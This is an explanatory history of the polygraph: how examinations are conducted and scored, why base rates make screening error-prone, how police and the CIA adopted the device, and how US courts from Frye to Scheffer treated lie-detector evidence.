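# How Lie Detectors Gained Authority Without Proof: Courts, Employers, Governments and AI Honesty Certification

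## What the polygraph measures and how a test is judged

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure, pulse, and skin conductance (how easily the skin carries a small electric current, which changes with sweat) while the person answers questions. An examiner compares the recordings across questions and gives an opinion on whether the person was lying. American psychologists and police officers developed the method in the years after 1915. The popular name "lie detector" dates from the same era, and people have argued ever since about whether the instrument deserves it.

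Most American courts exclude polygraph results from trials, following a line of rulings that began with *Frye v. United States* in 1923. But federal agencies use the same kind of test when deciding who may hold a security clearance, which permits access to classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, set out the rules for those tests in *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020). Agency heads choose whether to test. The basic examination covers espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unreported foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government systems. Some agencies add crime, drug use and false statements on security forms. A person who refuses without good reason risks being denied a clearance or losing one.

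According to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Must Clarify Polygraph Policy* (2018), guidelines revised in 2017 forbid agencies to deny or revoke a security clearance on a "technical call", meaning the examiner's reading of the chart, unless they also have other significant information about the person. This protection is limited because an examiner who sees an unfavorable chart normally continues questioning, and whatever the person then admits may count as such information.

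Scientific doubt has not stopped the government from using the polygraph. When James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, issued an earlier version of the directive, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, concluded that polygraph testing was "here to stay" despite considerable scepticism among scientists. A security officer may be content with a test that gets people to talk, but a judge needs to know whether the result is right.

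### The examination, step by step

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wrote that the polygraph had undergone no significant changes in nearly 50 years, according to Federal News Network's report on an IARPA contest for ways to measure how well credibility tests work. Older descriptions of the method therefore still apply. One of the fullest is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Academies. The committee followed the screening examinations that the Department of Energy gave to people in sensitive posts.

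The examination opens with an interview in which the examinee consents and the examiner explains the instrument and reviews the questions, so that nothing in the test comes as a surprise. At the Department of Energy, the examinee also gave the answers in advance. The interview is partly meant to ensure that both people understand the words in the same way, which matters when a question is as broad as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person.

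The examiner may also use this pretest interview to convince the examinee that the instrument will catch any lie. The National Research Council described a demonstration that some examiners stage. The examinee picks a card or number, then answers "no" when asked about each possible choice, including the one they picked. The examiner points to the place on the chart where the lie shows. In some versions, the examiner has stacked the deck and already knows the answer.

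The examiner then attaches the sensors. Two air-filled tubes, one around the upper chest and one around the abdomen, record breathing. Two small plates on the fingers measure skin conductance, and a medical blood pressure cuff on the upper arm tracks the heart and circulation. Older instruments drew the signals with pens on a moving strip of paper. A computer now stores the record, but examiners still call it a chart.

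The examinee answers only "yes" or "no". Each run of questions takes four to seven minutes, then the examiner deflates the cuff and the examinee rests before the next run. Strictly speaking, the polygraph *test* is only these runs, and the *examination* is the whole encounter. At the Department of Energy, an examination took about two and a half hours when nothing needed following up.

People's bodies differ too much for any fixed level of sweating or blood pressure to mean anything, so the examiner compares a person's reactions to the relevant questions, which concern the matter at issue, with their reactions to other questions. In one common scoring method, the examiner gives a plus when the other question drew the larger reaction and a minus when the relevant question did. A total above one cut-off counts as truthful, a total below another counts as deceptive, and anything in between is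 inconclusive. At the Department of Energy, a colleague, a supervisor and a quality-control examiner also read the chart. The possible opinions were "no significant response", "significant response" and "no opinion".

After a significant response, the examiner questions the examinee further, and may remark that they seem to be having a problem with a particular question and ask why. Sometimes the examinee has misunderstood the question, so the examiner rewords it and repeats the test, and sometimes the examinee admits to something. The examiner can alternate between interview and test several times. Many of the admissions that agencies value come from the post-test interview.

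### What the examiner infers

This equipment measures physical responses, not lies, and the National Research Council noted that practitioners do not claim otherwise. Their theory is that lying causes fear of detection or some other arousal, which affects breathing, pulse and the skin. The examiner infers arousal from these physical responses, then infers lying from the arousal.

The second step is the weak one. A truthful person may be afraid of not being believed, or simply nervous about the test. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people from stigmatized groups, and truthful people whom others already think guilty, may react in the way examiners expect of liars. The Department of Energy's terms blurred the difference between reacting and lying. A "significant response" is a bodily reaction, which the chart records, but the department's regulations also defined an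 opinion called "deception indicated", which is a conclusion about the person's state of mind that the chart does not record.

The examiner also affects the result. Examiners form impressions during the interview and often know something of the case beforehand, and both can affect how they ask the questions and read the chart. Many people in the field believe that suspects do better with a "friendly" examiner hired by the defence than with one from the prosecution. The committee found this plausible and compared it with white-coat hypertension, the rise in blood pressure that some patients show only in front of a doctor. It thought it misleading to treat the examination as a purely physiological measurement, since the result depends on the interrogation as well as the instrument.

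### Question formats

Examiners use three main formats, which differ in what they set the relevant questions against.

The relevant-irrelevant test, the oldest polygraph test, mixes questions such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" with neutral ones such as "Is today Monday?" The examiner takes a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of deception. But an innocent suspect can also tell which questions matter, and may react more strongly to them.

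The comparison question test, which older sources call the control question test, replaces the neutral questions with uncomfortable ones, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" The examiner assumes that a truthful person will worry more about these questions and a deceptive person more about the relevant ones. The Department of Energy used this format for its standard screening test, while the National Security Agency used the relevant-irrelevant format in some of its screening.

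The concealed information test is meant to detect whether a person knows details of an event. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask whether the thief came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window or the balcony. The examiner repeats this with several sets of options to see whether a suspect who denies knowing anything reacts most to the right answers. The examiner must know details of the event that an innocent person would not, so the test is no use for ordinary screening.

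### Occasions for testing

In a specific-incident test, the examiner asks about one known event, for example whether the person planted a particular bomb or took a particular file home yesterday. It is usually clear what would count as a truthful answer.

When current employees are screened, the questions have to be general because there is no specific event to ask about, and people can honestly disagree about what the questions cover. Someone who once mentioned a project to a colleague who lacked the right clearance may not know whether answering "no" to a question about unauthorized disclosure is a lie. Examinees may think they are lying when their answer is factually true, or the reverse. The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers.

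Screening applicants requires a further inference, because the employer wants to know what a person will do later. Applicants to the US border agency, for instance, answer questions about illegal drug use, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2018). An agency that uses such answers to predict later conduct must assume that a person who lies about one kind of past misbehaviour is more likely to commit another kind in future. Every pre-employment test relies on some assumption like this, but an error in it adds to any error in the chart. The National Research Council thought it plausible that polygraph testing is easiest with specific incidents and hardest with applicants, and warned against applying accuracy estimates from one use to another.

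Real cases do not always fit these categories. In September 2026 the Pentagon was requiring about 50 members of the Joint Staff, its planning and advisory body, to take polygraph tests over a leak about munitions stocks, according to press reports in The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026). An examiner in such an inquiry can ask about a single known event, as in a burglary investigation, but must ask dozens of people, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with the leak.

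### Validity, utility and error

A household smoke alarm illustrates the terms scientists use to judge a test. *Validity* is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, so a valid alarm sounds when there is a fire and otherwise stays silent. *Reliability* is consistency, so a reliable alarm responds to the same smoke in the same way every time. An alarm with no battery is reliable, because it never sounds, but it has no validity. A *false positive* occurs when the alarm sounds over burnt toast, and a *false negative* when it stays silent during a real fire. The *base rate* is the share of evenings on which the house is on fire. *Utility* is the good the alarm does whether or not it can detect smoke. For example, tenants may stop smoking in bed because they believe a dead alarm works.

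In polygraph testing, a false positive is a truthful person whom the examiner judges deceptive, and a false negative is a deceptive person whom the examiner judges truthful. The base rate is the share of people tested who are actually deceptive.

The base rate is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose that the alarm catches every fire, that it goes off falsely on one evening in a hundred, and that the house catches fire on one evening in ten thousand. Over ten thousand evenings, the alarm will sound about 101 times. About 100 of those alarms will be false, even though the alarm is a good one, because fires are so rare.

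Spies are rare too. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph test more accurate than the evidence gave any reason to expect. An agency can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing. The committee worked out the results for two choices:

| Where the agency sets the cut-off | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
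|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| High, to spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the low cut-off, about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the high one, it is about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If the same test were used on two burglary suspects, one of them guilty, a failed result would be far more likely to be correct, because half of the people tested would be deceptive.

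Much of a polygraph test's utility depends on what the examinee believes. Some people confess before the examiner has recorded any charts, which helps the investigator but is no evidence that a chart can reveal a lie. Nor is it evidence of lie detection when fear of the test keeps someone from applying for a sensitive job. The National Research Council did not doubt examiners' stories of serious crimes that came to light only in a polygraph examination, but it pointed out that these admissions might be due to the test, the interviewer's skill, the examinee's fear or some mixture of them. It also noted that official reports on screening programmes did not distinguish between detecting a lie and drawing out an admission.

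If a polygraph examination's successes come from fear of the machine, the examination will fail against a well-trained spy who knows the machine's limits and does not fear it. Polygraph examinations, like other interrogations, can also produce false confessions, which the committee thought should probably count against the test's utility.

### Timeline, 1915–2026

- **1915:** William Moulton Marston, a psychology student at Harvard, begins testing blood pressure as a sign of lying.
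- **1921:** John Larson builds a recording lie detector for the police in Berkeley, California.
- **1923:** An appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejects Marston's test as evidence in *Frye v. United States*.
- **1983:** The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, publishes *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*.
- **1988:** Congress passes the Employee Polygraph Protection Act.
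- **1998:** The Supreme Court upholds the military's ban on polygraph evidence in *United States v. Scheffer*.
- **1999:** The Department of Energy sets up its polygraph screening programme.
- **2003:** The National Research Council publishes *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*.
- **2011:** A polygraph requirement for applicants to the US border agency becomes law.
- **2020:** The revised ODNI directive on polygraphs for security clearances takes effect.
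- **2026:** News organizations report polygraph tests for about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff.

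## How police and government agencies took up the lie detector, 1915–1960

### Psychologists and the courts

The first people to promote lie detection in the United States hoped to use it in court. Hugo Münsterberg, a German psychologist who came to Harvard in 1892 and headed its psychology laboratory, showed in experiments how badly witnesses remember events, and argued that courts should let psychologists test them. One of his methods was word association, in which the experimenter reads out a word, times the reply and looks for signs of emotion. In 1908, according to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*, Münsterberg proposed that courts might also judge deception from blood pressure. He presented his case to the public in *McClure's Magazine* and then in a book.

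John Henry Wigmore, dean of Northwestern University's law school and the country's leading expert on evidence, replied with a long satire in a law review, in which the psychologist Münsterberg is tried for professional negligence and the jury finds against him. *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article on the origins of the *Frye* case, suggests that Wigmore was most offended that a man without legal training was telling lawyers what should count as evidence. Sigmund Freud had raised a more basic problem with word association, which was that the person might be reacting to something unrelated to the crime.

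William Moulton Marston, one of Münsterberg's students, began studying blood pressure in 1915. According to his son, Marston's wife Elizabeth gave him the idea after noticing that her blood pressure seemed to climb when she was angry or excited. Marston took readings about five times a minute with a cuff and stethoscope while he asked questions, then drew a curve through the points. He called the method a "practically infallible" test of deception.

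In 1917 Marston offered the method to the National Research Council, which was advising the government on wartime science, as a way to catch spies. He wired the council that he had "remarkable results" from 30 tests. John Shepard, who led the council's review, thought sweating and changes in the blood vessels would be more sensitive signs than blood pressure, but that any of them could have so many causes that an examiner could hardly ever decide an individual case. He also proposed changes to the experiments to guard against bias. According to many later accounts, Marston worked for the council, but the council found in its own archives that it had neither hired him nor sponsored his research.

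Marston later wrote that, by his own count, his test had given the right answer in 97 of 100 criminal cases in Boston. That figure measures accuracy only if someone knew, without relying on the test, who was lying in each case. Criminal courts seldom have that information, and a conviction does not provide it.

After an appeals court rejected his test in the *Frye* case, Marston took it to audiences that demanded less proof that it worked. In 1928 he tested blonde, brunette and red-haired showgirls on a New York stage to see whether hair colour was related to emotion. In 1938 he appeared in advertisements for Gillette, in which men attached to lie detectors shaved half the face with a Gillette blade and half with another brand. According to PBS's *The Lie Detector* (2023), a documentary that draws on several historians, Gillette asked John Larson, another lie-detector pioneer, to check the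 results, and Larson found no difference between the brands. Marston then offered him $30,000 to endorse the claims. Larson refused and reported him to the FBI.

Marston's reputation survived this. When FBI director J. Edgar Hoover asked the National Research Council about Marston's work in 1935, it referred him to five publications, all by Marston.

### Larson's machine and his doubts

The historian Ken Alder told the Chicago broadcaster WTTW (2023) that police reform was the immediate reason lie detection got started in the United States. In the early 1920s, American detectives solved most cases by confession, and many got confessions by the "third degree", which meant beating or torturing the suspect. August Vollmer, the police chief in Berkeley, California, gave his officers scientific tools such as fingerprinting partly to make them obey the law.

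In 1921 Vollmer asked Larson, an officer with a doctorate in physiology, to build a machine. Marston had taken only a handful of separate readings, but Larson's device recorded blood pressure and breathing continuously on a permanent paper chart that other people could examine.

Vollmer sent Larson to investigate thefts at College Hall, a boarding house for about ninety women students in Berkeley. The stolen items included jewellery, silk underwear, registered letters, and $45 that one student had hidden in a textbook, according to an excerpt from Alder's history in University of Nebraska Press' *Off the Shelf* (2009). Larson tested the residents in turn, mixing questions about the thefts with neutral ones. One student, Helen Graham, reacted strongly and confessed after repeated questioning. She left town, and newspapers celebrated the case.

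Then the thefts started again. Graham wrote to Larson that she had been hiding something else. According to PBS, she had been sexually abused when she was young, and confessed because she feared the machine would expose her past. Alder said that Larson never became sure she was the thief, even though the police had a reaction on the chart and a confession that seemed to explain it.

In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Alder writes that Larson's tests revealed secrets such as midnight poker games, shoplifting, pregnancies and attempted abortions, "often without solving the original crime itself". An examiner could easily take these discoveries as evidence that the machine worked, even when the thief was still unknown.

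Around the time of the Frye trial, Larson wrote to Marston about problems in his own records. He offered to send charts of people who "have lied without any appreciable change of blood pressure" and charts that showed extreme changes. Marston's test would have passed the first group as truthful. Larson concluded that no existing test could positively identify deception. He moved to Chicago to study psychiatry and for a time was wary of using his machine in criminal cases. He preferred to call it an "emotion recorder".

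### Keeler, confessions and the humane alternative

Leonarde Keeler, who had assisted Larson while still in high school, had fewer scruples. He turned Larson's delicate apparatus into a portable box that ordinary police officers could operate, and added electrodes to measure skin conductance. He patented the machine and controlled who could buy it. Larson had published in scientific journals and tried to standardize the interview. Keeler did not systematically submit his method to peer review, and he wanted examiners to have more discretion.

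In 1930 Keeler joined the new crime laboratory at Northwestern University, which Chicago businessmen had backed after the St. Valentine's Day Massacre, a gangland killing in 1929. Wigmore endorsed the laboratory. He had quarreled with Münsterberg about evidence at trial, while the laboratory was meant to help the police.

Few police forces were interested at first. Jimmy Walker, the mayor of New York, said the night-stick worked far better than new scientific ideas. But in 1931 a government study, the Wickersham Report, documented police brutality across the country, and the Supreme Court later barred confessions obtained by violence. Detectives still needed confessions, and Keeler's lie detector offered a way to get them. The timing supports Alder's view that police reform made police more receptive to the lie detector. But Keeler was also marketing his machine hard in the same years, so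 it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

The machine appealed to reformers because nobody had to touch the suspect except to attach the sensors, and because a machine had no prejudices. It also seemed to protect innocent people, who might otherwise confess just to stop a beating.

In practice, Keeler largely sold the police a way of questioning people. He attributed much of the device's success to "the psychological effect it has in bringing about confessions". Courts admitted confessions even when they refused to admit the device's charts as evidence. Keeler also introduced the card demonstration, which he rigged with a marked deck.

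*The Lie Detectors* (Alder, 2009) reports surveys from the 1930s that show how much confession rates depended on the questioning. Keeler and his followers obtained confessions from about 60 per cent of the people they accused of lying, compared with 6 per cent for the Indiana State Police. The Indiana examiner had trained under Larson, who told his pupils never to bluff a suspect into confessing.

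A tenfold gap between examiners using the same general technique looks more like a difference in interrogation than in lie detection, although the comparison relies on only one police force, whose suspects may have differed from Keeler's. The 60 per cent figure cannot measure accuracy, because it leaves out liars whom the examiners cleared and, as Alder points out, does not show whether the confessions were true. Alder called Keeler's version of the machine a "technological placebo" that worked largely to the extent that people believed in it.

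The main reply to the reformers depends on the same belief. The historian Geoffrey Bunn, cited in *Frye's Backstory*, argued that a polygraph can be as coercive as a rubber hose, because police can tell a suspect that he has failed whether or not he has. A suspect who thinks the machine never errs, even an innocent one, may decide that nobody will believe his denials and that confessing is his best chance.

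Krapohl (2007) acknowledged in the polygraph examiners' own journal that innocent people had confessed to very serious crimes after police polygraph tests and had gone to prison. He added that, beyond a handful of confirmed cases, there were no data on how common such confessions were.

The humane argument for the polygraph has some force, because a suspect is better off facing a polygraph than a beating. But that benefit depends on the police giving up violence, and PBS's historians note that beatings continued after 1931. The argument also does not show that confessions obtained with the polygraph were more reliable than those obtained by force. Larson eventually described the lie detector, as many places used it, as "nothing more than a psychological third degree".

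Hoover's FBI held back from using the lie detector. According to Invention & Technology, Hoover turned against the device after a test wrongly identified a kidnapping suspect in Florida. Many other police agencies adopted it during the 1930s and 1940s.

### Oak Ridge and the search for disloyalty

Keeler had been testing bank and department store employees since the early 1930s, and after the Second World War he introduced routine screening to the government. In 1946 he went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States processed uranium for atomic bombs, with instructions to assess the workers' loyalty, integrity, reliability, mental stability and suitability. Most of these are judgements about character, which a yes-or-no answer about a past event cannot settle.

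Accounts of the programme's size differ widely. In an early article that the National Research Council quotes, Alder wrote that Keeler tested all 690 employees of one contractor. PBS reports that the programme grew to test 5,000 people every six months. In his 2009 essay, Alder wrote that it tested all 18,000 residents of the town. The two smaller numbers may describe different stages of the programme, but the largest is hard to reconcile with them.

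The tests were officially voluntary, but very few workers dared to refuse. Many lost their jobs because of the tests, and the programme ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion. The dismissals show that managers acted on the results, but not that the people dismissed were disloyal or that those who stayed were loyal.

By then the lie detector had become useful in politics even when nobody took the test. In 1948 Richard Nixon, then a congressman, asked Alger Hiss, a former State Department official accused of working for the Communists, whether he would let Keeler test him. Hiss raised objections and never took the test, and his credibility suffered. Nixon later said he knew nothing about polygraphs except that "they'll scare the hell out of people".

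### The CIA's first polygraph programme

In late 1947, the newly founded CIA hired Cleve Backster, an army interrogator, to design a screening test. According to *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan, 2017), a history by a former agency examiner, the test covered crime, blackmail, drugs, alcohol, homosexuality, involvement with communism, leaks and contacts with foreigners. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, then Director of Central Intelligence, approved the test as a voluntary experiment.

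More than 100 employees lost their clearances in the first year because of information from their tests. As word spread, volunteers became scarce, and the CIA extended testing to job applicants. In October 1950 it set up a unit to run the programme. The polygraph's standing rose again during the Korean War, when CIA examiners tested agents returning from North Korea and discovered that Chinese intelligence had taken over the operation. The agency then used the polygraph far more on foreign agents.

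The Korean case is better evidence than a dismissal because the examiners found a real enemy operation. But the agency could not calculate an error rate from it without also knowing how many double agents passed and how many honest agents failed.

The CIA's *Security Program of the Central Intelligence Agency 1941-68* (1973), an internal history, records that many employees resigned when security officers confronted them with their polygraph results. Censors removed the numbers before the document was released. Employees might have resigned because the charts were right, or because they felt humiliated or expected to be fired anyway. In 1968 the head of the polygraph unit told Sullivan that nobody had lost a clearance or been refused a job without admitting to something disqualifying. If so, the agency was relying on admissions rather than on charts alone.

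The CIA also did not know which admissions pointed to a future traitor. Its historian conceded that it still lacked a "precise yardstick" for judging whether a person could be trusted with secrets, because many people who would never become traitors had the same traits as those who did. In 1960 the agency's inspector general noted that nobody had done extensive research to establish which applicants were security risks. Sheffield Edwards, the director of security, replied the next year that such a project would take two to four years and might produce nothing of value. He recommended that his office support the medical staff's existing research instead. According to Sullivan, the CIA did no research on polygraph methods or equipment for about two decades after the early 1950s.

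Officials treated homosexuality as a security risk on the theory that a secret made a person vulnerable. In the 1950s, the State Department alone forced out about 1,000 employees as homosexuals. PBS reports that the accused could try to clear themselves with a lie-detector test but had very little chance of succeeding. Even if an examiner correctly determined that a man was gay, that did not show whether he was a spy.

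### Where the historians disagree

The historians agree that scientific evidence of accuracy did not win the lie detector its place. They disagree about what did.

Alder gives most weight to police reform and to an American habit of handing contentious judgements to machines. He also argues that scientific criticism cannot eliminate the lie detector because its "habitat" is newspapers, comic books, television and political theatre. *America's Two Gadgets* (Alder 2007) compares it to the atomic bomb, another device whose power lay partly in deterrence.

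Bunn starts earlier, with nineteenth-century European criminologists who considered criminals a distinct biological type. On his account, a lie detector made sense only once people believed that anybody might be hiding guilt, an idea that journalists, novelists and filmmakers helped to spread. Bunn (2019) calls lie detection "spectacular science", meaning that it depended on sensational publicity to work at all. Reviewing Bunn's book, the historian Tal Golan (Golan (2014), in *The Truth Machine*) observed that Bunn and Alder both give popular culture more credit than any single inventor. But Golan thought that Bunn had not explained why a science that developed in Europe was received most warmly in America.

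In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Lie Detector Tests Can’t Be Trusted*, John Baesler, a historian of the Cold War polygraph, argues that the test spread because it was useful to bureaucracies. Security offices had never defined what made an employee trustworthy, and the polygraph gave them grounds for turning people away. It also let officials say that they were hunting for traitors without using the methods of a police state, much as Vollmer's generation had presented it as an alternative to beatings.

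For the CIA, Baesler's explanation seems the strongest, since the agency's own records contain many resignations and admissions but little research. But it partly depends on the other two explanations. Employees would have had much less reason to confess to a machine they thought was useless, and by 1947 they had been reading about the lie detector in newspapers and magazines for 25 years.

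## Court rulings on lie-detector evidence since Frye

Police chiefs and security officers could use the lie detector without proving that it worked, but a lawyer who wanted a jury to hear about it had to persuade a judge first. In 1922, two inexperienced lawyers in Washington, D.C., tried to do this for a client who had confessed to murder and then retracted the confession.

### The Frye case

On a Saturday night in November 1920, someone shot Robert Brown, a doctor who ran an insurance company, in the front hall of his house. *On Evidence*, by the historian Jill Lepore (2015), describes Brown as the richest Black man in Washington. His family and his company offered a $1,000 reward, but nothing came of it until the next summer, when the police arrested a young man, James Frye, for a robbery. A dentist whose office Frye sometimes worked in told them that Frye had admitted killing Brown. Frye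 then confessed. He said he had gone to Brown for medicine he could not pay for, Brown had knocked him down, and the gun had gone off in the struggle.

At his trial Frye said the confession was false and accused the dentist of the killing. He claimed that a detective and the dentist had talked him into confessing by promising that the police would drop the robbery charge and that he would get part of the reward. By his account, the murder charge would then collapse because he had an alibi. The alibi turned out to be weak because his lawyers could only read out one witness's deathbed statement, and the woman he said he had been with never testified.

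Frye's lawyers, Richard Mattingly and Lester Wood, were taking William Marston's evening course in legal psychology at American University. On 10 June 1922 they brought him to the jail. Marston put a blood-pressure cuff on Frye, asked him some unrelated questions and then detailed ones about the case, and concluded that his denial was true. Lepore argues that the aim was less to defend Frye than to get the new science into court. Marston wrote to the evidence scholar Wigmore that he had expected to lose at trial and wanted a Supreme Court precedent.

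The trial judge, Walter McCoy, would not let Marston testify or let the lawyers present his qualifications. McCoy said the jury had to decide whether Frye was telling the truth on the witness stand in July, not whether he had told it in jail in June. He also said that judging witnesses was the jury's job, and that courts did not admit experimental methods until their results were common knowledge, as with the telephone. When Mattingly offered a new test under the court's supervision, McCoy replied that it was too late. He admitted that he had spent less than five minutes on Marston's papers and meant to read them after his vacation.

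In those five minutes, though, McCoy had noticed a flaw in Marston's claim that later events had confirmed his test results in Boston criminal cases. In one case, the confirmation included the judge's later actions, and McCoy could not tell whether the judge had acted on other information or on the test itself. If the judge had relied on the test, the confirmation would have been circular.

The jury took less than an hour to convict Frye of second-degree murder, and McCoy sentenced him to life in prison. According to *Frye's Backstory*, Marston later claimed to have saved Frye's life because the jurors had heard that the lie detector cleared him. Lepore thinks the jurors believed the gun had gone off by accident. That detail came from the confession, which Marston's test had supposedly shown to be a lie.

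Mattingly and Wood filed their appeal on 1 March 1923. Five days later federal agents arrested Marston on fraud charges over a failed fabric business. He denied the charges, and prosecutors dropped the case the following January. Lepore suggests that the arrest, which the Washington papers reported, may explain why the appeal judges wrote so little. This is possible, but it is a guess, because the judges mentioned neither Marston nor his arrest.

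Frye stayed in prison until his parole in 1939, and the government turned down his repeated requests for a pardon. He complained that his lawyers had recorded more than a hundred objections at the trial but appealed only on the lie detector. A later story that another man's confession had overturned his conviction is false, though even the Office of Technology Assessment (1983) repeated it in *Controversy Over Polygraph Testing Validity*.

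### The general-acceptance test

The appeals court ruled in December 1923, in a 669-word opinion that cited no earlier case and no scientific work. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Frye v. United States*, began by summarizing the theory behind Marston's test. According to this theory, lying takes effort that telling the truth does not, and a liar's struggle to control the fear of detection raises blood pressure. A truthful but nervous person would show the highest pressure at the start of the examination and then calm down.

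Van Orsdel then set out the rule that made the case famous. A judge has to identify the scientific principle or discovery behind an expert's opinion, and lets the jury hear the expert only if that principle has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The court found that Marston's test did not yet have enough recognition among physiologists and psychologists.

Under *Frye*, a judge asks whether the experts best able to measure a test's accuracy accept it, rather than measuring accuracy. The court therefore did not find that the test was inaccurate. Relying on experts is sensible as long as everyone agrees on who they are. With the polygraph, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, a judge could choose experts from physiology, psychology or polygraphy itself, and polygraph examiners would presumably accept the polygraph. Some judges deferred to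 scientists, while others refused to decide reliability by counting how many experts accepted the test.

The test could also exclude evidence that was more reliable than what courts already admitted. In death-penalty cases, judges let psychiatrists predict whether a defendant would be violent again, although the Supreme Court had acknowledged that such predictions were right no more than a third of the time.

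### Surveys of scientists

Several researchers have polled scientists about the polygraph. In 1982 the Gallup Organization interviewed members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research, who study how mental states relate to bodily reactions. Susan Amato repeated the survey in 1993 for a master's thesis, under the guidance of Charles Honts, a psychologist who often testifies for the polygraph. *The Validity of the Lie Detector* (1997), by the prominent critics Iacono and Lykken, reports a survey that used different questions and included members of the same society and fellows of the American Psychological Association's general psychology division. Honts and colleagues presented a fourth survey in 2002, which added members of the American Psychology-Law Society.

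Minzner (2004), in *Lee v. Martinez*, a New Mexico Supreme Court ruling on polygraph evidence, set the four side by side:

| Survey | Replies | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1982 | 155 psychophysiologists, chosen at random | Which of four statements best describes polygraph interpretation? | 61% useful alongside other information; 32% questionable; 3% useless |
| Amato, 1993 | 136 psychophysiologists, about 30% of those asked | The same | 60% useful alongside other information; 37% questionable; 2% useless |
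| Iacono and Lykken, 1997 | 195 of 216 psychophysiologists; 168 of 249 general psychologists | Does the comparison question test rest on sound psychological principles or theory? | Yes: 36% and 30% of those with an opinion |
| Honts and colleagues, 2002 | 38 of 366 psychophysiologists; 55 of 205 psychology-law members | Do polygraph studies in peer-reviewed journals use generally accepted scientific methods? | Yes: 91% and 96% |

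These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. Gallup's respondents could call the polygraph "a useful diagnostic tool when considered with other available information" even if they thought little of the theory behind it. Gallup also asked about polygraph tests in general. When Iacono and Lykken asked separately about the concealed information test, 77 per cent of the psychophysiologists called it sound. Honts and colleagues asked about the quality of published research, not whether the test works, and only about one in ten of the psychophysiologists replied.

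Most of Iacono and Lykken's respondents also thought that people could easily learn to beat the test and that courts should not admit the results. A contributor to *The Scientific Validity of Polygraph*, a thread on AntiPolygraph.org, quotes one of the survey items. Of the psychophysiologists with an opinion, 99 per cent agreed that a person could beat the comparison question test by exaggerating reactions to the comparison questions.

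Supporters of polygraph evidence criticized Iacono and Lykken's 1997 survey in a brief to the Supreme Court. They objected that its cover letter had presented the survey as being about what courts should admit, which is a legal question. They also said that the average respondent had read or heard only 2.6 papers or talks on the comparison question test. Iacono and Lykken, they added, had left three leading supporters, including Honts, out of the sample and had not shared their data for reanalysis.

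Three more favourable replies among nearly 200 would hardly have changed the result. The point about reading is more serious, but Gallup and Amato surveyed members of the same society and may have had equally uninformed respondents. If only people who have studied the polygraph closely count, the field shrinks to a small group of specialists who regularly testify against one another. Minzner concluded that scientists had neither generally accepted the comparison question test nor uniformly rejected it, and gave the surveys little weight. Under *Frye*, the lack of general acceptance would have been enough to exclude the test.

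### What Daubert changed

In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, enacted in 1975, had replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts. Federal judges must now decide whether expert evidence is relevant and reliable. They consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether its field generally accepts it, which had been the sole test under *Frye*.

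State courts were free to keep the old rule, and Lepore wrote in 2015 that fifteen states and the District of Columbia still used it. According to *The Limits of the Polygraph* in Issues in Science and Technology, judges in those jurisdictions increasingly mix the two approaches.

Supporters of the polygraph tried again under the new standard and mostly lost. Richard Knowles, a trial judge whose findings Minzner attached to her opinion, reviewed the cases in 2003 and found that only two federal appeals circuits still banned polygraph evidence absolutely. Trial judges in the other circuits could admit it but rarely did. In 1999 one appeals court upheld its exclusion because nobody knew the error rate of real-life examinations, scientists disagreed about the theory, and no standards controlled the practice.

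Judges could also exclude polygraph evidence under Rule 403, which applies when the danger that evidence will mislead the jury or waste time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Several appeals courts let them do so without a full hearing on the science. Connecticut's Supreme Court went further in 1997. It assumed, for the sake of argument, that the polygraph could satisfy *Daubert* and kept its ban anyway, so better validation studies alone would not have changed the ruling.

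### United States v. Scheffer

In March 1992 Edward Scheffer, an airman in California, volunteered as an informant for Air Force drug investigators, who told him they would occasionally ask him to take drug and polygraph tests. In April he gave a urine sample. Before the result came back, an Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph test and saw no deception when he denied having used drugs since he enlisted. The urine sample contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial Scheffer testified that he had not knowingly taken the drug, and he wanted to use the polygraph result to support his testimony.

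The military judge refused to admit Scheffer's polygraph evidence under Military Rule of Evidence 707. The rule bars polygraph results, examiners' opinions, and any mention that a person took, refused or offered to take a test. The president had issued the rule in 1991, after the highest military court ruled that the accused could try to show that such evidence was admissible. The court-martial convicted Scheffer of drug use, absence without leave and writing bad cheques. A military appeals court then decided, by three votes to two, that a total ban violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

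The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one. Justice Clarence Thomas (1998) wrote in *United States v. Scheffer* that there was no scientific consensus that polygraph evidence was reliable, and all eight accepted this reason. Some researchers put the accuracy of the comparison question test at about 87 per cent, while others thought it little better than tossing a coin. The eight concluded that a total ban was not arbitrary when opinion was so divided. They also agreed that the ban had done little damage to Scheffer's defence, since he could still tell the court his own version of events.

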